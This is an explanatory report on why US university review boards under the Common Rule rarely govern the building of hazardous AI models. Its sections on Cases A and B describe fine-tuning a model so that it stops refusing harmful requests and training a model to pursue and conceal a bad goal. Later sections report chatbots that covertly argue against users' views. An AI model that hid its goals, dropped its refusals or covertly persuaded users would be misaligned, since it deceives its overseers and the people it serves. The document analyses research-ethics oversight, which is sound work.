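# Why university institutional review boards rarely have jurisdiction over machine learning models

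## What an institutional review board is and which research it governs

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve certain research on people before it begins. Universities, hospitals and some companies run these boards. The boards' authority comes mainly from the Common Rule, a policy on protecting human subjects that many federal agencies share. Board staff usually cite the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) version, 45 CFR part 46.

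The Common Rule protects the people whom researchers study and does not cover the safety of what researchers build. A university laboratory can therefore train an AI model that helps with dangerous requests, or one that pursues a harmful goal, and in most cases no review board has jurisdiction. Under the law, jurisdiction depends on who pays for the project, what the university has promised, whether the activity counts as research and whether it has a human subject.

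### Where review boards came from

The boards are a response to medical research that abused people. In the syphilis study at Tuskegee, researchers from the US Public Health Service denied treatment to poor African American men in rural Alabama to watch the disease progress. At Willowbrook, researchers deliberately gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children living in an institution. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) quotes a history from the American Medical Association's ethics journal that traces the present rules to scandals like these.

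The National Research Act of 1974 called on organizations that conduct research to set up review boards, as a former board chair recounts in *Research Ethics From the Inside*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1979 a national commission issued the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on people. In 1991 HHS and 15 other departments and agencies adopted a single text, known as the Common Rule because they share it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule was based on Belmont's principles and barely changed until 2017.

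By that time, a lot of health research consisted of analyzing stored data and tissue without any contact with patients. The agencies published a revised rule in January 2017. They postponed it by a year, and the general compliance date became January 21, 2019, although institutions could move older studies onto the new terms from July 2018. The agencies had considered extending the rule to tissue samples that carry no identifying information, but the final version in the Federal Register, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), dropped the idea. They kept the rule limited to research in which there is an identifiable person to protect.

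HHS may revise the Common Rule again. It has listed an update among its planned deregulatory actions, and in September 2026 Gill, a critic of the plan, reported that officials were still preparing the proposed text. A revision meant to reduce burdens on researchers seems unlikely to add a duty to review AI models.

### Who sits on a board and what it can do

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires a board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, either by affiliation or through close family. Members with a conflicting interest must stay out of the review, except to answer questions. The board can invite outside experts to help with an unfamiliar subject, but they cannot vote.

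A board can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or reject it. If it rejects a study, it must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond. Ordinary approval requires a majority vote of the members present at a meeting, and at least one of those present must be a nonscientist. Under a faster procedure, the chair or an experienced member can alone approve minor changes and listed kinds of study that pose minimal risk, but only the board can reject a study.

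The board continues to oversee a study after approving it. At least once a year, it normally reviews any study that needed a full board meeting. It can also send someone to observe the research, and it can suspend or end its approval if the researchers break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot allow a covered study to proceed without the board's approval.

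These are strong powers for a university committee. The former chair writing in Issues in Science and Technology ran a consulting firm's board, and reports that the firm could not begin work with human subjects, or earn the revenue from it, until the board approved the project. Departments without a seat on the board began to ask for one.

The board had limited influence in another case the same chair describes. A manufacturer had dumped carcinogenic runoff into a community's water supply, and its lawyers hired the firm to study the health effects, using specifications that the chair thought would badly understate them. When the board pushed for a sounder design, the client cancelled the contract. The chair suspects that it then found a more compliant contractor.

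Under the regulations, the board has authority only over research that the Common Rule covers. If a project falls outside the rule, the board's chair has no power under the rule to stop it or ask for changes, even if the chair finds the project alarming.

### Federal money, assurances and state law

The Common Rule applies to human-subjects research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, provided the agency has adopted the rule. *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects*, a 2017 document from HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), lists 17 agencies that had done so, including the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce, all plausible funders of a machine learning group. Others adopted it later, including AmeriCorps, the national service agency, which brought its own research under the rule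 from November 29, 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

"Support" can mean more than a grant. The 2017 terms, which no longer apply, counted "any funding or other support" from the government, which would presumably have included free computing time on a federal machine. The head of the agency makes the final judgment in any dispute about whether the rule covers a particular activity.

Money is also how the government enforces the rule. In February 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reminded applicants that nobody may start a nonexempt human-subjects study with its support until a board has approved it and NIH has the date of approval, a notice that University of Iowa's *NIH Reminder of Requirement for Certification of IRB Approval* (2026) passed on to researchers there. ("Nonexempt" leaves out exempt research, which is human-subjects research in a listed low-risk category that escapes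 most of the rule's requirements.)

A university that wants federal money for such studies must first file an assurance, a written promise to follow the rule. OHRP accepts only one kind, the Federalwide Assurance, and other participating agencies can rely on it. OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form* reports 12,533 active assurances in February 2025.

Older guidance may mention a box on the form that, for years, let a US institution apply the rule to all its nonexempt human-subjects research, whoever funded it. *The Implications of “checking the box” on Your Federalwide Assurance* (Kelly, 2024), written by an OHRP compliance analyst, explains that ticking the box gave OHRP authority to investigate studies without HHS funding, which often surprised institutions. OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) listed the box among the items it planned to remove, and HHS updated the form in March 2026. OHRP's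 *FWA Form to 2029* now covers only research that a Common Rule agency conducts or supports, and institutions cannot use it to add other research.

In its explanation of the change, OHRP says that a university can still hold its privately funded researchers to the same standard through its own policy, but that OHRP will not oversee that research. A foundation-funded survey might therefore need board approval at one university and not at another.

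State law is the other possible source of a duty. The Common Rule leaves in place any state or local law that gives human subjects extra protection, and Kelly warned institutions that some states regulate research outside the federal rule. CITI Program's *OHRP Updates the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)* names Virginia as a state that linked its own protections to the box now removed from the FWA form. When a member of the public raised this problem during the consultation, OHRP replied that it had delayed the change to give institutions time to talk to their legislatures, and that its form does not directly affect state law. A board officer in Virginia with a privately funded project would want a lawyer's opinion.

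These extensions matter less for hazardous AI models, though, because they cover only research with human subjects. The old box and university policies that copy the Common Rule bring in more of that research, and the state laws that the rule preserves also protect human subjects. Replacing a company's grant with a federal one does not change whether a laboratory's research has human subjects. The consulting firm in Issues in Science and Technology eventually committed all its human-subjects research to board review, regardless of the client. Although its board was keen to see more projects, it concluded that work without true human subjects, such as evaluations of how a federal initiative was managed, was outside its review.

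### What counts as research

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", a category that expressly includes development, testing and evaluation. The definition varies little between funders because participating agencies adopt a common text. The wording in the Social Security Administration's *Definitions for purposes of this policy*, for example, matches the HHS version. It also does not matter whether the grant program is called research, or whether the investigator is a professor or a student.

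Most academic model-building easily meets this test. Suppose a group fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The group measures how often the model refuses requests before and after fine-tuning, and writes up the results for a conference. The procedure is systematic, and the group publishes the results to tell others something about models beyond its own.

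Some work with models fails the test because it isn't meant to add to general knowledge. For example, a library's technical staff might adjust a chatbot so that it gives the right opening hours, or a student might follow a tutorial to see whether it works. A laboratory that checks one product for one company, with no plan to publish, is a harder case. The answer depends on what the laboratory designed the exercise to find out, and two board officers could reasonably disagree.

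The rule also lists four activities that do not count as research even if they look like it:

- journalism, history, biography and similar work that focuses on the specific individuals it describes
- public health surveillance that a health authority conducts or authorizes
- the collection of information by or for criminal justice agencies, for their own legal purposes
- operational activities that an agency authorizes in support of intelligence, defense or other national security missions

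Only the national security item seems at all relevant to machine learning, and it covers operations. A university group that publishes papers funded by a Defense Department grant would find it hard to describe its experiments as operations.

Arguing that building a model is not "research" is a weak way to avoid review, and usually an unnecessary one, because the Common Rule covers only research involving human subjects. A human subject is, roughly, a living individual about whom the researcher gathers information by dealing with that person, or whose identifiable private information the researcher handles. Whether building a model requires review usually depends on this definition.

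Researchers in every field find it confusing to work out when a study needs board approval. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) reports that this was a common question in emails the office received between 2020 and 2024. Universities have procedures for answering it. For example, William & Mary's *IRB/Human Ethics Initial Form Update* (2025) added an option, separate from the application for a full review, for researchers who only want to know whether their project is human-subjects research. If a review office decides that a project lies outside the Common Rule, it issues a not-human-subjects determination.

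Many people in machine learning have had little reason to learn these rules. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, noted that review boards had historically been rarer in computer science than in the social and biomedical sciences, but that this was changing, partly because more computing research was using human participants or their data. A researcher who trains a model without contacting the board may be careless, or may have correctly concluded that the law does not require review.

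### Model artifacts and five test cases

A machine learning experiment can leave behind something that anyone with a copy can run, whereas a drug trial leaves behind data and perhaps some frozen samples. The term *model artifact* covers the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), fine-tuned adapters (small sets of extra weights that change how a larger model behaves), the training data, attack prompts (inputs that get a model to misbehave) and the code that produces them.

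A *hazardous model* is one that could cause serious harm if someone released it, stole it or ran it carelessly. It might be a *jailbroken model*, which someone has altered or prompted so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, or a *deliberately misaligned model*, which researchers have trained to have a bad goal or habit so that they can study it. Researchers also call a deliberately misaligned model a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

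The Common Rule's definitions have no equivalent term. They cover biospecimens, such as blood and tissue, and information about people. Federal discussion of AI and the rule has also focused on the people whose data researchers use. The Congressional Research Service's April 2026 overview raised two AI questions for policymakers: whether the rule protects people well enough when researchers use their identifiable information to develop AI applications, and whether AI now makes it too easy to identify the people in "anonymous" data. The overview did not list how a finished model could affect everyone else as an issue.

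Five hypothetical projects illustrate the limits of an institutional review board's jurisdiction. All five take place at the same US university and have National Science Foundation grant funding, and the researchers intend to publish. The projects therefore do not differ in whether they have federal support or meet the definition of research.

- Case A: A group takes an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tunes it to stop refusing harmful requests. Software scores the answers automatically.
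- Case B: A group trains a model to pursue a bad goal and to keep that goal hidden. Only other models test it.
- Case C: Researchers recruit 40 students to attempt a set of tasks. Some have the help of the model from Case A and the others work without it.
- Case D: A group fine-tunes a model on the private records of named people.
- Case E: Researchers set up an AI agent, a model that can take actions by itself, and have it post on a live internet forum. The users do not know about it.

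Of the five cases, A and B could easily leave behind the most dangerous files, and they are the only two in which the researchers neither deal with other people nor use anyone's private records. Case C differs from Case A in that it involves 40 students, but both use the same jailbroken model, so a thief who copied it would get the same thing from either project.

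## Whether a model-building project has a human subject

The Common Rule defines a human subject in one long sentence, at 45 CFR 46.102(e). The subject must be a living individual about whom a researcher, professional or student, does at least one of two things:

- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses, studies or analyzes it
- obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information

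Both also cover biospecimens, which machine learning groups rarely handle. If the researchers do neither, the project has no human subject and a board has no jurisdiction over it under the rule.

### The definition phrase by phrase

A model is not a "living individual", even if it can hold a conversation or play a character, and neither is an invented person in a data set. The phrase also excludes the dead, but that rarely helps a group that trains on a large body of text. The University of Washington's *WORKSHEET Human Subjects Research Determination* (2025), which researchers use to check whether they need review, requires them to assume that the people in their data are alive unless they specifically know otherwise.

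"Interaction" means communication or interpersonal contact between the researcher and the subject. "Intervention" includes physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and changes a researcher makes to a person or their surroundings for the study. Washington's worksheet includes virtual surroundings as well as physical ones. An automated test of a model involves neither interaction nor intervention. A script sends a list of prompts to the model, stores the replies and passes them to a second model for scoring. Even when researchers type prompts themselves, they are exchanging text with software.

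Research that collects information by interacting with people involves human subjects even if the information is anonymous. Pratt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research*, a training session for researchers at the University of California San Diego, gave the example of an anonymous survey of students' political opinions. Removing names afterwards makes no difference because, as HHS explains in its 2018 guidance on coded data, the researcher who removed them had dealt with the people directly and might still be able to work out who they were. But a second laboratory that downloads the anonymous answers to fine-tune a model has not interacted with anyone, so its project can have no human subjects even though the original survey did.

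The second part of the definition doesn't require contact with a person, but the information must be both private and identifiable. Private information includes information about behavior in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording. It also includes information that people gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows or can readily work out whose it is, or if the person's identity is attached to it.

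Weights are long lists of numbers, and attack prompts are usually text that researchers or other models wrote. Neither normally contains private information that a researcher could link to someone, but training data is more likely to. For example, if volunteers donate their past chatbot conversations to a laboratory, they are human subjects because they have interacted with the researchers. If the conversations contain private details about a volunteer's sister, and the researchers can tell who she is, then under Washington's worksheet, she is a human subject too.

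HHS advises anyone applying the definition to focus on what the researchers obtain. A stranger harmed by a model after it leaves the laboratory does not become a human subject, because the researchers never obtained information about that person.

### The dispute over "about whom"

Review offices disagree about how much the words "about whom" exclude. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a separate ethics review they set up for AI projects at Stanford University. They report that boards such as Stanford's see no human subject in a project about an algorithm rather than human behavior, and that most AI research therefore falls outside the boards' jurisdiction.

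The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the head of HHS, took a different view. Its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) discusses a researcher who scrapes pictures of faces from websites to characterize human faces in general. The pictures might not seem to be "about" the people in them, because the researcher does not want to learn anything about a particular person.

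SACHRP compared this with collecting laboratory results to establish the normal range for a test, where the researcher has no interest in any one person's result but the same "about whom" condition applies. The committee concluded that the rule was never meant to make boards ask whether identifiable data are about someone, and that asking would needlessly complicate decisions on exemptions. This is advice to the department, and universities do not have to follow it.

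Some universities take a position between the two. Washington's 2025 worksheet requires the information collected to be about the person, even if the study's topic is not. Under this test, a survey that asks teachers how many pupils are in their classes is not about the teachers. A study in which students think aloud while they try out a new computer interface is about the students, even though the researcher only cares about the interface. Pratt likewise classed a de-identified data set for training an algorithm as "about the individuals", but found no human subject because nobody could identify them.

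Washington's reading fits the regulation better than the practice Bernstein and colleagues describe. In the definition, "about whom" describes the information the researcher obtains, not the topic of the resulting paper. If the topic determined whether a project had human subjects, a group could read thousands of named patients' psychiatric notes and have none, as long as it wrote only about the model it trained on the notes.

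The two readings can lead to the same result. If a project used scraped photos to build a face recognition model, a board that looks at the topic would find no human subject. A board that follows SACHRP would ask whether the photos are private and identifiable. If they came from ordinary public websites, most offices would probably say that they are not private, so this board would also find no human subject. The two boards would disagree if the photos came from a dermatology clinic's files with the patients' names attached, because under SACHRP's reading those patients would be human subjects, whatever the researchers were building.

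Posts are similar, although a post about the writer's own divorce is more clearly about the writer. For posts on an open forum, both readings usually lead to the same result. A support group that admits only approved members is different because its members may reasonably expect privacy. Washington's worksheet describes some social media as "semi-private" and almost always treats information as private if the researcher needs permission to get it.

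If every board adopted SACHRP's reading, more data-driven projects would come before them, but not the ones that build the most dangerous models. A group that removes a model's refusals using text it wrote itself uses no identifiable private information, so a board's reading of "about whom" makes no difference.

### Public data, de-identified data and exempt research

Many AI projects that use information about people avoid full review, either because the information does not meet the definition or because the project is exempt. Under Washington's worksheet, for example, publicly available data are not private, so a study that uses only such data has no human subjects. The same is true of coded data, in which a number replaces each name, if the researchers have no access to the key.

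The second of these results depends on what the researcher can find out, even if someone else knows more. Suppose a hospital sends a laboratory coded records and keeps the key. HHS would not consider the laboratory's work to involve human subjects if, for instance, the two had signed an agreement that the hospital would not release the key while the patients were alive. If the laboratory later learned who some of the patients were, the project would then involve human subjects and would need review unless an exemption applied.

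Exemptions are for projects that do have human subjects. The one that matters most for machine learning, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4), covers "secondary research", which reuses information that someone collected for another purpose. The University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)* gives the conditions, any one of which is enough. They include:

- The identifiable private information is publicly available.
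- The researcher records the information so that nobody can readily tell who the people are, does not contact them and does not re-identify them.
- The research only involves collecting and analyzing identifiable health information whose use is already regulated by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

The first condition is odd, since information that anyone can look up is usually not private to begin with. According to an older federal answer in *FAQs from Applicants*, archived in 2013, the drafters had sources such as census data in mind. One hard case is a company's personnel files that thieves have posted online. Anyone can download them, but the employees never expected publication. A careful board officer would not assume that the exemption covers a model trained on those files.

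SACHRP thought the exemption could cover much AI research, and was uneasy about that. The committee noted that this approach predates the widespread use of AI and very large data sets, and concluded that much AI research complied with the rule but might not protect people well enough. By its account, the projects left for review were those using nonpublic data that the researcher could readily link to people and that no other privacy law covered. Even for these, it expected most boards to find minimal risk, use the faster review procedure and waive consent.

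De-identification is also less reliable than it was when the agencies wrote the definition. Combining several harmless data sets can reveal who someone is. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County's *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information* asks researchers to contact the university's compliance office if they plan to merge public data sets in a way that raises this risk. The rule requires the agencies to reexamine the definition of "identifiable" at least every four years and to publish a list of techniques that turn anonymous data into identifiable data. SACHRP called the reexamination overdue in 2022.

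*For the Record* (2025), a newsletter from the University of Washington's review office, announced that the university would adopt a wider reading of "human subject" from September 2, 2025, without waiting for the agencies. The new reading requires review for some AI research that reuses de-identified data, if a medical school researcher leads the project, the data come from the university's medical system, and re-identification could expose sensitive information such as health or financial records. Review is not required if the data stay in a secure university environment or a certified intermediary finds a low risk of re-identification.

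A university can therefore ask its board to review more AI research without waiting for a new federal rule. But Washington did this to protect the people in the data. A group there that used only invented text to train a model to hide a harmful goal would still have no human subjects.

### Models that reproduce personal details

Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data word for word, which researchers call memorization. If the reproduced text includes someone's diagnosis or home address, a researcher who runs the model might be "generating" identifiable private information. The agencies added the verb "generate" when they revised the Common Rule, and it could in theory bring a lot of model testing under the rule.

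They do not seem to have intended that. Merrimack College's *The Common Rule*, a guide to the revised text, explains that the new wording clarified the definition without expanding it. SACHRP linked the word to the risk that researchers could identify people by combining data sets, even if no single data set named them.

The closest official guidance is in the agencies' explanation of the final rule in the Federal Register (2017). The agencies considered a researcher who holds anonymous data and could use some technique to work out whose it is. They concluded that the researcher has identifiable private information only after applying the technique and generating that information.

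If the same reasoning applies to models, neither downloading weights that may contain memorized details nor running the model on ordinary tasks creates a human subject. An extraction attack is different, because the researcher writes prompts to make the model output its training data. If the attack produces a patient's private notes and the researcher can tell who the patient is, "generates" seems a fair description. Text from a public web page, however, probably was not private. A group testing someone else's model may not know which kind of text went into it.

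This question is not settled. The agencies were writing about re-identifying data and tissue, which is not quite the same as a model repeating a stored sentence. Inference is even harder to classify. A model might work out from a named woman's shopping that she is probably pregnant, though she never told anyone and nobody recorded it. That inference may still count as private information, because the regulation only lists what the term "includes", and the list may not be complete. SACHRP worried that researchers could recreate sensitive details about "virtual subjects" in this way, and asked the health secretary to consider whether identifiability was still a useful dividing line.

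In practice, review offices seem to treat memorization as a risk in projects that already have human subjects. In the slides *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, Huang (2026), who reviews AI studies for Emory University's board, gives the example of an Emory team that fine-tunes a language model on clinical notes to predict Alzheimer's disease. Huang would ask whether the model could reveal a patient's details and whether the team will keep or share the weights. The slides present Huang's own view, not Emory policy. Under this approach, the board examines the model only because the team trained it on patients' records.

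### The FDA's definition

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for research on the products it regulates, which include some medical software. Its general definition of a human subject covers a person who takes part in research by receiving the product or serving as a control. For medical devices, it also covers a person on whose specimen researchers use an experimental device. Washington's worksheet applies this even to anonymous specimens.

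According to NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, FDA rules treat human data as a human subject, much like a specimen, whether or not the data is identifiable. ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI.) A researcher who trains a model on de-identified patient data to find people likely to develop a disease therefore needs board review from the training stage, although the Common Rule alone would not require it.

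Institutions differ on when FDA rules apply to model-building. Eto and Lifson (2024), in *AI FAQ*, drawing on their experience at the Mayo Clinic but not speaking for it, agreed that identifiability matters only under the Common Rule. But they thought the FDA's specific rules for testing devices should apply only once the software has a defined medical use, which usually comes after the exploratory stage. Washington's worksheet requires both an intention to develop information for the FDA and physical use of the product that is not left entirely to a clinician. According to Pratt, San Diego does not usually apply FDA rules to its own part of a project if it only sends data to an outside developer who keeps the model. A team training a tumor detector on anonymous scans could plausibly need review at NIH but not at Washington.

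A team cannot rely on the Common Rule's exemptions once FDA rules apply. Pratt told San Diego's researchers that the FDA has no equivalent categories and that its rules always require annual review. The FDA proposed in 2022 to bring its rules closer to the Common Rule, but the Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026 that the proposal was still not final.

None of this applies to a typical hazardous model. Software counts as a medical device because of its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease, and UMass Lowell's *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* notes that using AI does not by itself make a product a device. A chatbot that researchers have altered to help with cyberattacks has no medical purpose.

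### Decisions on Cases A, B and D

HHS recommends asking first whether an activity is research, then, if it is, whether it involves human subjects, and, if it does, whether it is exempt. All five hypothetical projects are research, so this section starts with the second question.

In Case A, a group fine-tunes an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests, and software scores the answers. We assume the group wrote the training examples or generated them with another model. The group communicates only with software, so it obtains no information from anyone by interaction or intervention. The examples contain nobody's private information. The downloaded weights might contain some memorized details, but the group does not try to extract them. Case A therefore has no human subject, and the review office should issue a not-human-subjects determination without considering an exemption.

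That answer could change if the group took the harmful requests in its training examples from a company's private chat logs, with account names attached, because it would then be obtaining identifiable private information. It could also change if the group tested the altered model by prompting it for private facts about named people, to see whether it will now disclose them, because the group may then be generating such information. The answer would also need another look if people scored the replies instead of software.

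Making the model more dangerous would not give the project a human subject. Case A has none, whether its model only swears or gives accurate instructions for a biological weapon. SACHRP wrote that the regulations leave boards little "wiggle room" on whether the Common Rule applies.

Case B also has no human subject. The group trains a model to pursue a bad goal and conceal it, and only other models test it. The experiment involves deception, but no person is deceived. If the scenarios and training text are invented, the group has no private information about anyone.

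Researchers often want a test like this to look realistic, which could bring a human subject into Case B. Suppose the group gives the model a simulated office job and fills the inbox with real employees' private emails, including their names. The employees would then be human subjects, even though the group only wants to know what the model does. Using fictional emails instead would remove the board's jurisdiction without making the model any safer.

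Case D, in which a group fine-tunes a model on the private records of named people, does have human subjects. Suppose the records are personnel files from a large employer. At least some of the people are presumably alive, the files describe them, and the group can read their names. On SACHRP's reading and Washington's, a board should consider the data as well as the topic, and it would find that the group is obtaining and using identifiable private information. A board that looked only at the topic might stop at "about whom", because the group is studying a model.

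The third question is whether Case D is exempt. The files are not public. The group keeps the names in its training data, so it has not recorded the information anonymously, and HIPAA does not normally govern an employer's personnel files. Case D therefore needs board approval, although the board might well use the faster procedure and waive consent.

Different facts would change that result. If the employer replaced the names with codes, removed other identifying details and agreed never to release the key, the group would probably have no human subjects. If the group saw the names but recorded only anonymous information, the project could be exempt. The project would also be exempt from most of the Common Rule if it used patient records and HIPAA regulated that use, but the group would still need the patients' authorization under HIPAA or a waiver from a review board or privacy board. If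 the group was building a diagnostic tool, it would also have to consider the FDA's rules.

### Exempt projects and who makes the decision

Researchers often describe any project that does not need full review as "exempt". For Case A that is wrong, because the exemptions apply only to research with human subjects. It is a more serious mistake for a group that uses identifiable records under an exemption to decide that it has no human subjects and can do as it likes with the data. The exemption may depend on a promise not to re-identify anyone, and some exemptions require a limited review by the board. The group loses the exemption if it does not meet the conditions.

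Universities also have their own procedures for exempt research. The University of the Incarnate Word in Texas, for instance, requires researchers to have the board confirm that a project is exempt.

Universities also differ on whether researchers may decide for themselves that a project has no human subjects. For research with coded data, HHS recommends, but does not legally require, that researchers not make this decision alone and that each university name someone who knows the regulations to make it. Washington lets most researchers decide for themselves with its worksheet and advises them to keep a completed copy to show to journals and conferences. The university kept that policy when it updated the worksheet in February 2026.

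For Cases A and B, a short worksheet is probably enough if the researchers know where all their data came from. Case D is a poor candidate for self-assessment because the group would have to judge what counts as identifiable and whether HIPAA applies, and it has an obvious interest in answers that let it start sooner. Experienced staff also find these questions difficult. PRIM&R's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)/ Big Data IRB Collaborative Working Group*, a collaboration between the research ethics association and 14 institutions, has produced a worksheet just for deciding whether an AI project that reuses data has human subjects.

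Some universities now ask about AI in their human-subjects applications. The University of Michigan added such questions in May 2026, according to its *AI Use in Human Research Studies*. Researchers must state whether the study uses AI, and whether the tool is supported by the university, commercial or public, or built by them or their collaborators. The questions apply only to AI in human research, so a group that correctly decides it has no human subjects would have no reason to answer them.

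## Projects in which people take part

If researchers test a jailbroken model using only software, the project is outside a board's jurisdiction. If they recruit students to use the model, or let it talk to strangers online, the project usually has human subjects and needs review. The board then looks at what those people agree to, what could happen to them and who sees their data. It considers the model only as something the subjects encounter, much as it would a questionnaire or an exercise bike.

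### Annotators and red-teamers

Many machine learning groups hire crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowdworkers label text, write questions or judge a model's answers. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argued that such projects are often not research on human subjects, even though the researchers communicate with the workers and use what they produce. Their test is whether the information the researchers analyze is about the workers or merely comes from them.

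Some crowdworkers are clearly subjects because the data describe their performance. In one experiment, workers read passages and wrote questions about them for 15 cents each, while a second group earned another 15 cents for every question that a model answered incorrectly. The researchers compared the two sets of questions to learn how the payment and the task changed what people wrote.

When a group hires people to mark the nouns and verbs in a text and then trains a model on the labels, the workers are extra members of the research team, not subjects. Kaushik and colleagues point out that researchers often label small data sets themselves. The task is the same whoever does it, so the hired workers are subjects only if the researchers are too, and researchers who label text are plainly not experimenting on themselves. If supplying information for a study were enough to make someone a subject,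 every laboratory's staff would be subjects too.

Universities differ on whether interviewing people about things or policies counts as human subjects research. The paper quotes guidance from Whittier College that such interviews, for example about cafeteria menus, may fall outside the definition. Loyola University's guidance included any published project that gathered data by interviewing, surveying or observing people.

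Of 703 papers that used crowdworkers at three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020, only 14, or about 2%, described a review by an institutional review board or an exemption. The other 689 didn't necessarily break the rules. Many may have had no human subjects, and some groups may have gone to their board without reporting it.

Kaushik and colleagues were more worried about a loophole. One team can collect data from workers, analyze only the part that is not about the workers, and publish the whole set without names. A second team can then use the anonymous data to study the workers. Both projects might avoid review, although a single team doing the same work would need it. Kaushik and colleagues proposed adding "releases" to the uses of information that make someone a subject. They admitted this would not stop one team from splitting its work into two private studies,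 and suggested that boards look at related studies together.

The same test applies to red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its faults. In one project the paper describes, crowdworkers tried to get unsafe replies out of a chatbot so that researchers could train a safer one. The researchers learned about the chatbot from its replies, so the workers may not have been subjects. But the team also sorted the workers' messages by type of offensive language, and someone could use that data to study which workers were prone to using such language.

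Someone who spends weeks reading a model's abusive output may have no review board protecting them, while someone who answers a short survey about that experience does. Kaushik and colleagues would protect the first person through employment and workplace safety rules. That classification seems right, but the rules may not help much if the worker is a contractor whom the laboratory never meets.

In Case A, software scores the jailbroken model's answers. If the group instead hired people to score them, and studied only the answers, the project would still have no human subject under this test, though an office that followed Loyola's guidance might disagree.

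### Trials of whether a model helps people do harm

A group that wants to know whether a model makes people more dangerous has to study people, usually by giving some participants the model and others only ordinary resources, then comparing how well they do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial of this kind in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus the participants made was a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The researchers assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies add to block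 dangerous requests.

Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and the people with models got further through the intermediate steps. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind current ones.

Advarra, a commercial review board, approved the trial's protocol and every amendment to it. The participants gave written consent and completed safety training before they started. They could withdraw without losing pay for the time they had already spent. Review boards ordinarily consider such protections for participants. A separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the wider effects the findings might have. It assessed the ethical risks of publishing them and authorized publication. Two of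 the trial's funders each had a representative on the advisory board.

The researchers set up the second board themselves, though the Common Rule did not require it. A less cautious or less well-funded team could have run the same trial with only the first board.

A trial that takes place entirely on computers raises fewer concerns for a board than one in a laboratory, because participants cannot spill a sample or catch an infection. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people without a science background answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with technical training did longer tasks that required programming. The information the models provided might have been just as sensitive as in a laboratory trial, but that is mostly a risk to people outside the study.

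### Persuasion experiments

Persuasion studies raise a different problem because the researchers are trying to change participants' minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people talked to a model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance on a British political issue. In one of the studies, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. A board would want to know how the researchers planned to debrief participants, particularly if the model had made false claims.

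*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

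The covert version had very little effect on people's opinions. A board has to decide whether to approve a study before anyone knows its effect, and it would also have to consider whether participants mind being misled even when their opinions don't change.

### The University of Minnesota and the Linux patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota experimented on people who, unlike the participants in these trials, had not joined a study. They sent deliberately flawed patches (proposed changes to code) to the developers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They wanted to know whether a small patch that appeared to fix a minor fault could introduce a security hole unnoticed.

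The security conference that accepted the resulting paper later published a statement by its program committee, IEEE S&P (2021). According to the committee, the researchers used two anonymous email addresses and sent three flawed patches, none of which the developers accepted. The committee wrote that a fourth, valid patch went into the kernel, whereas the university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) said that all four patches stopped at the review stage.

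The researchers had not consulted the university's review board when they posted the paper's abstract on Twitter in November 2020, after the conference had accepted it. Several people objected that the researchers had experimented on human subjects. The conference chairs then told the researchers to ask the board. They filed a form asking whether the project was human-subjects research, and the board decided that it was not. The conference kept the paper because of that decision.

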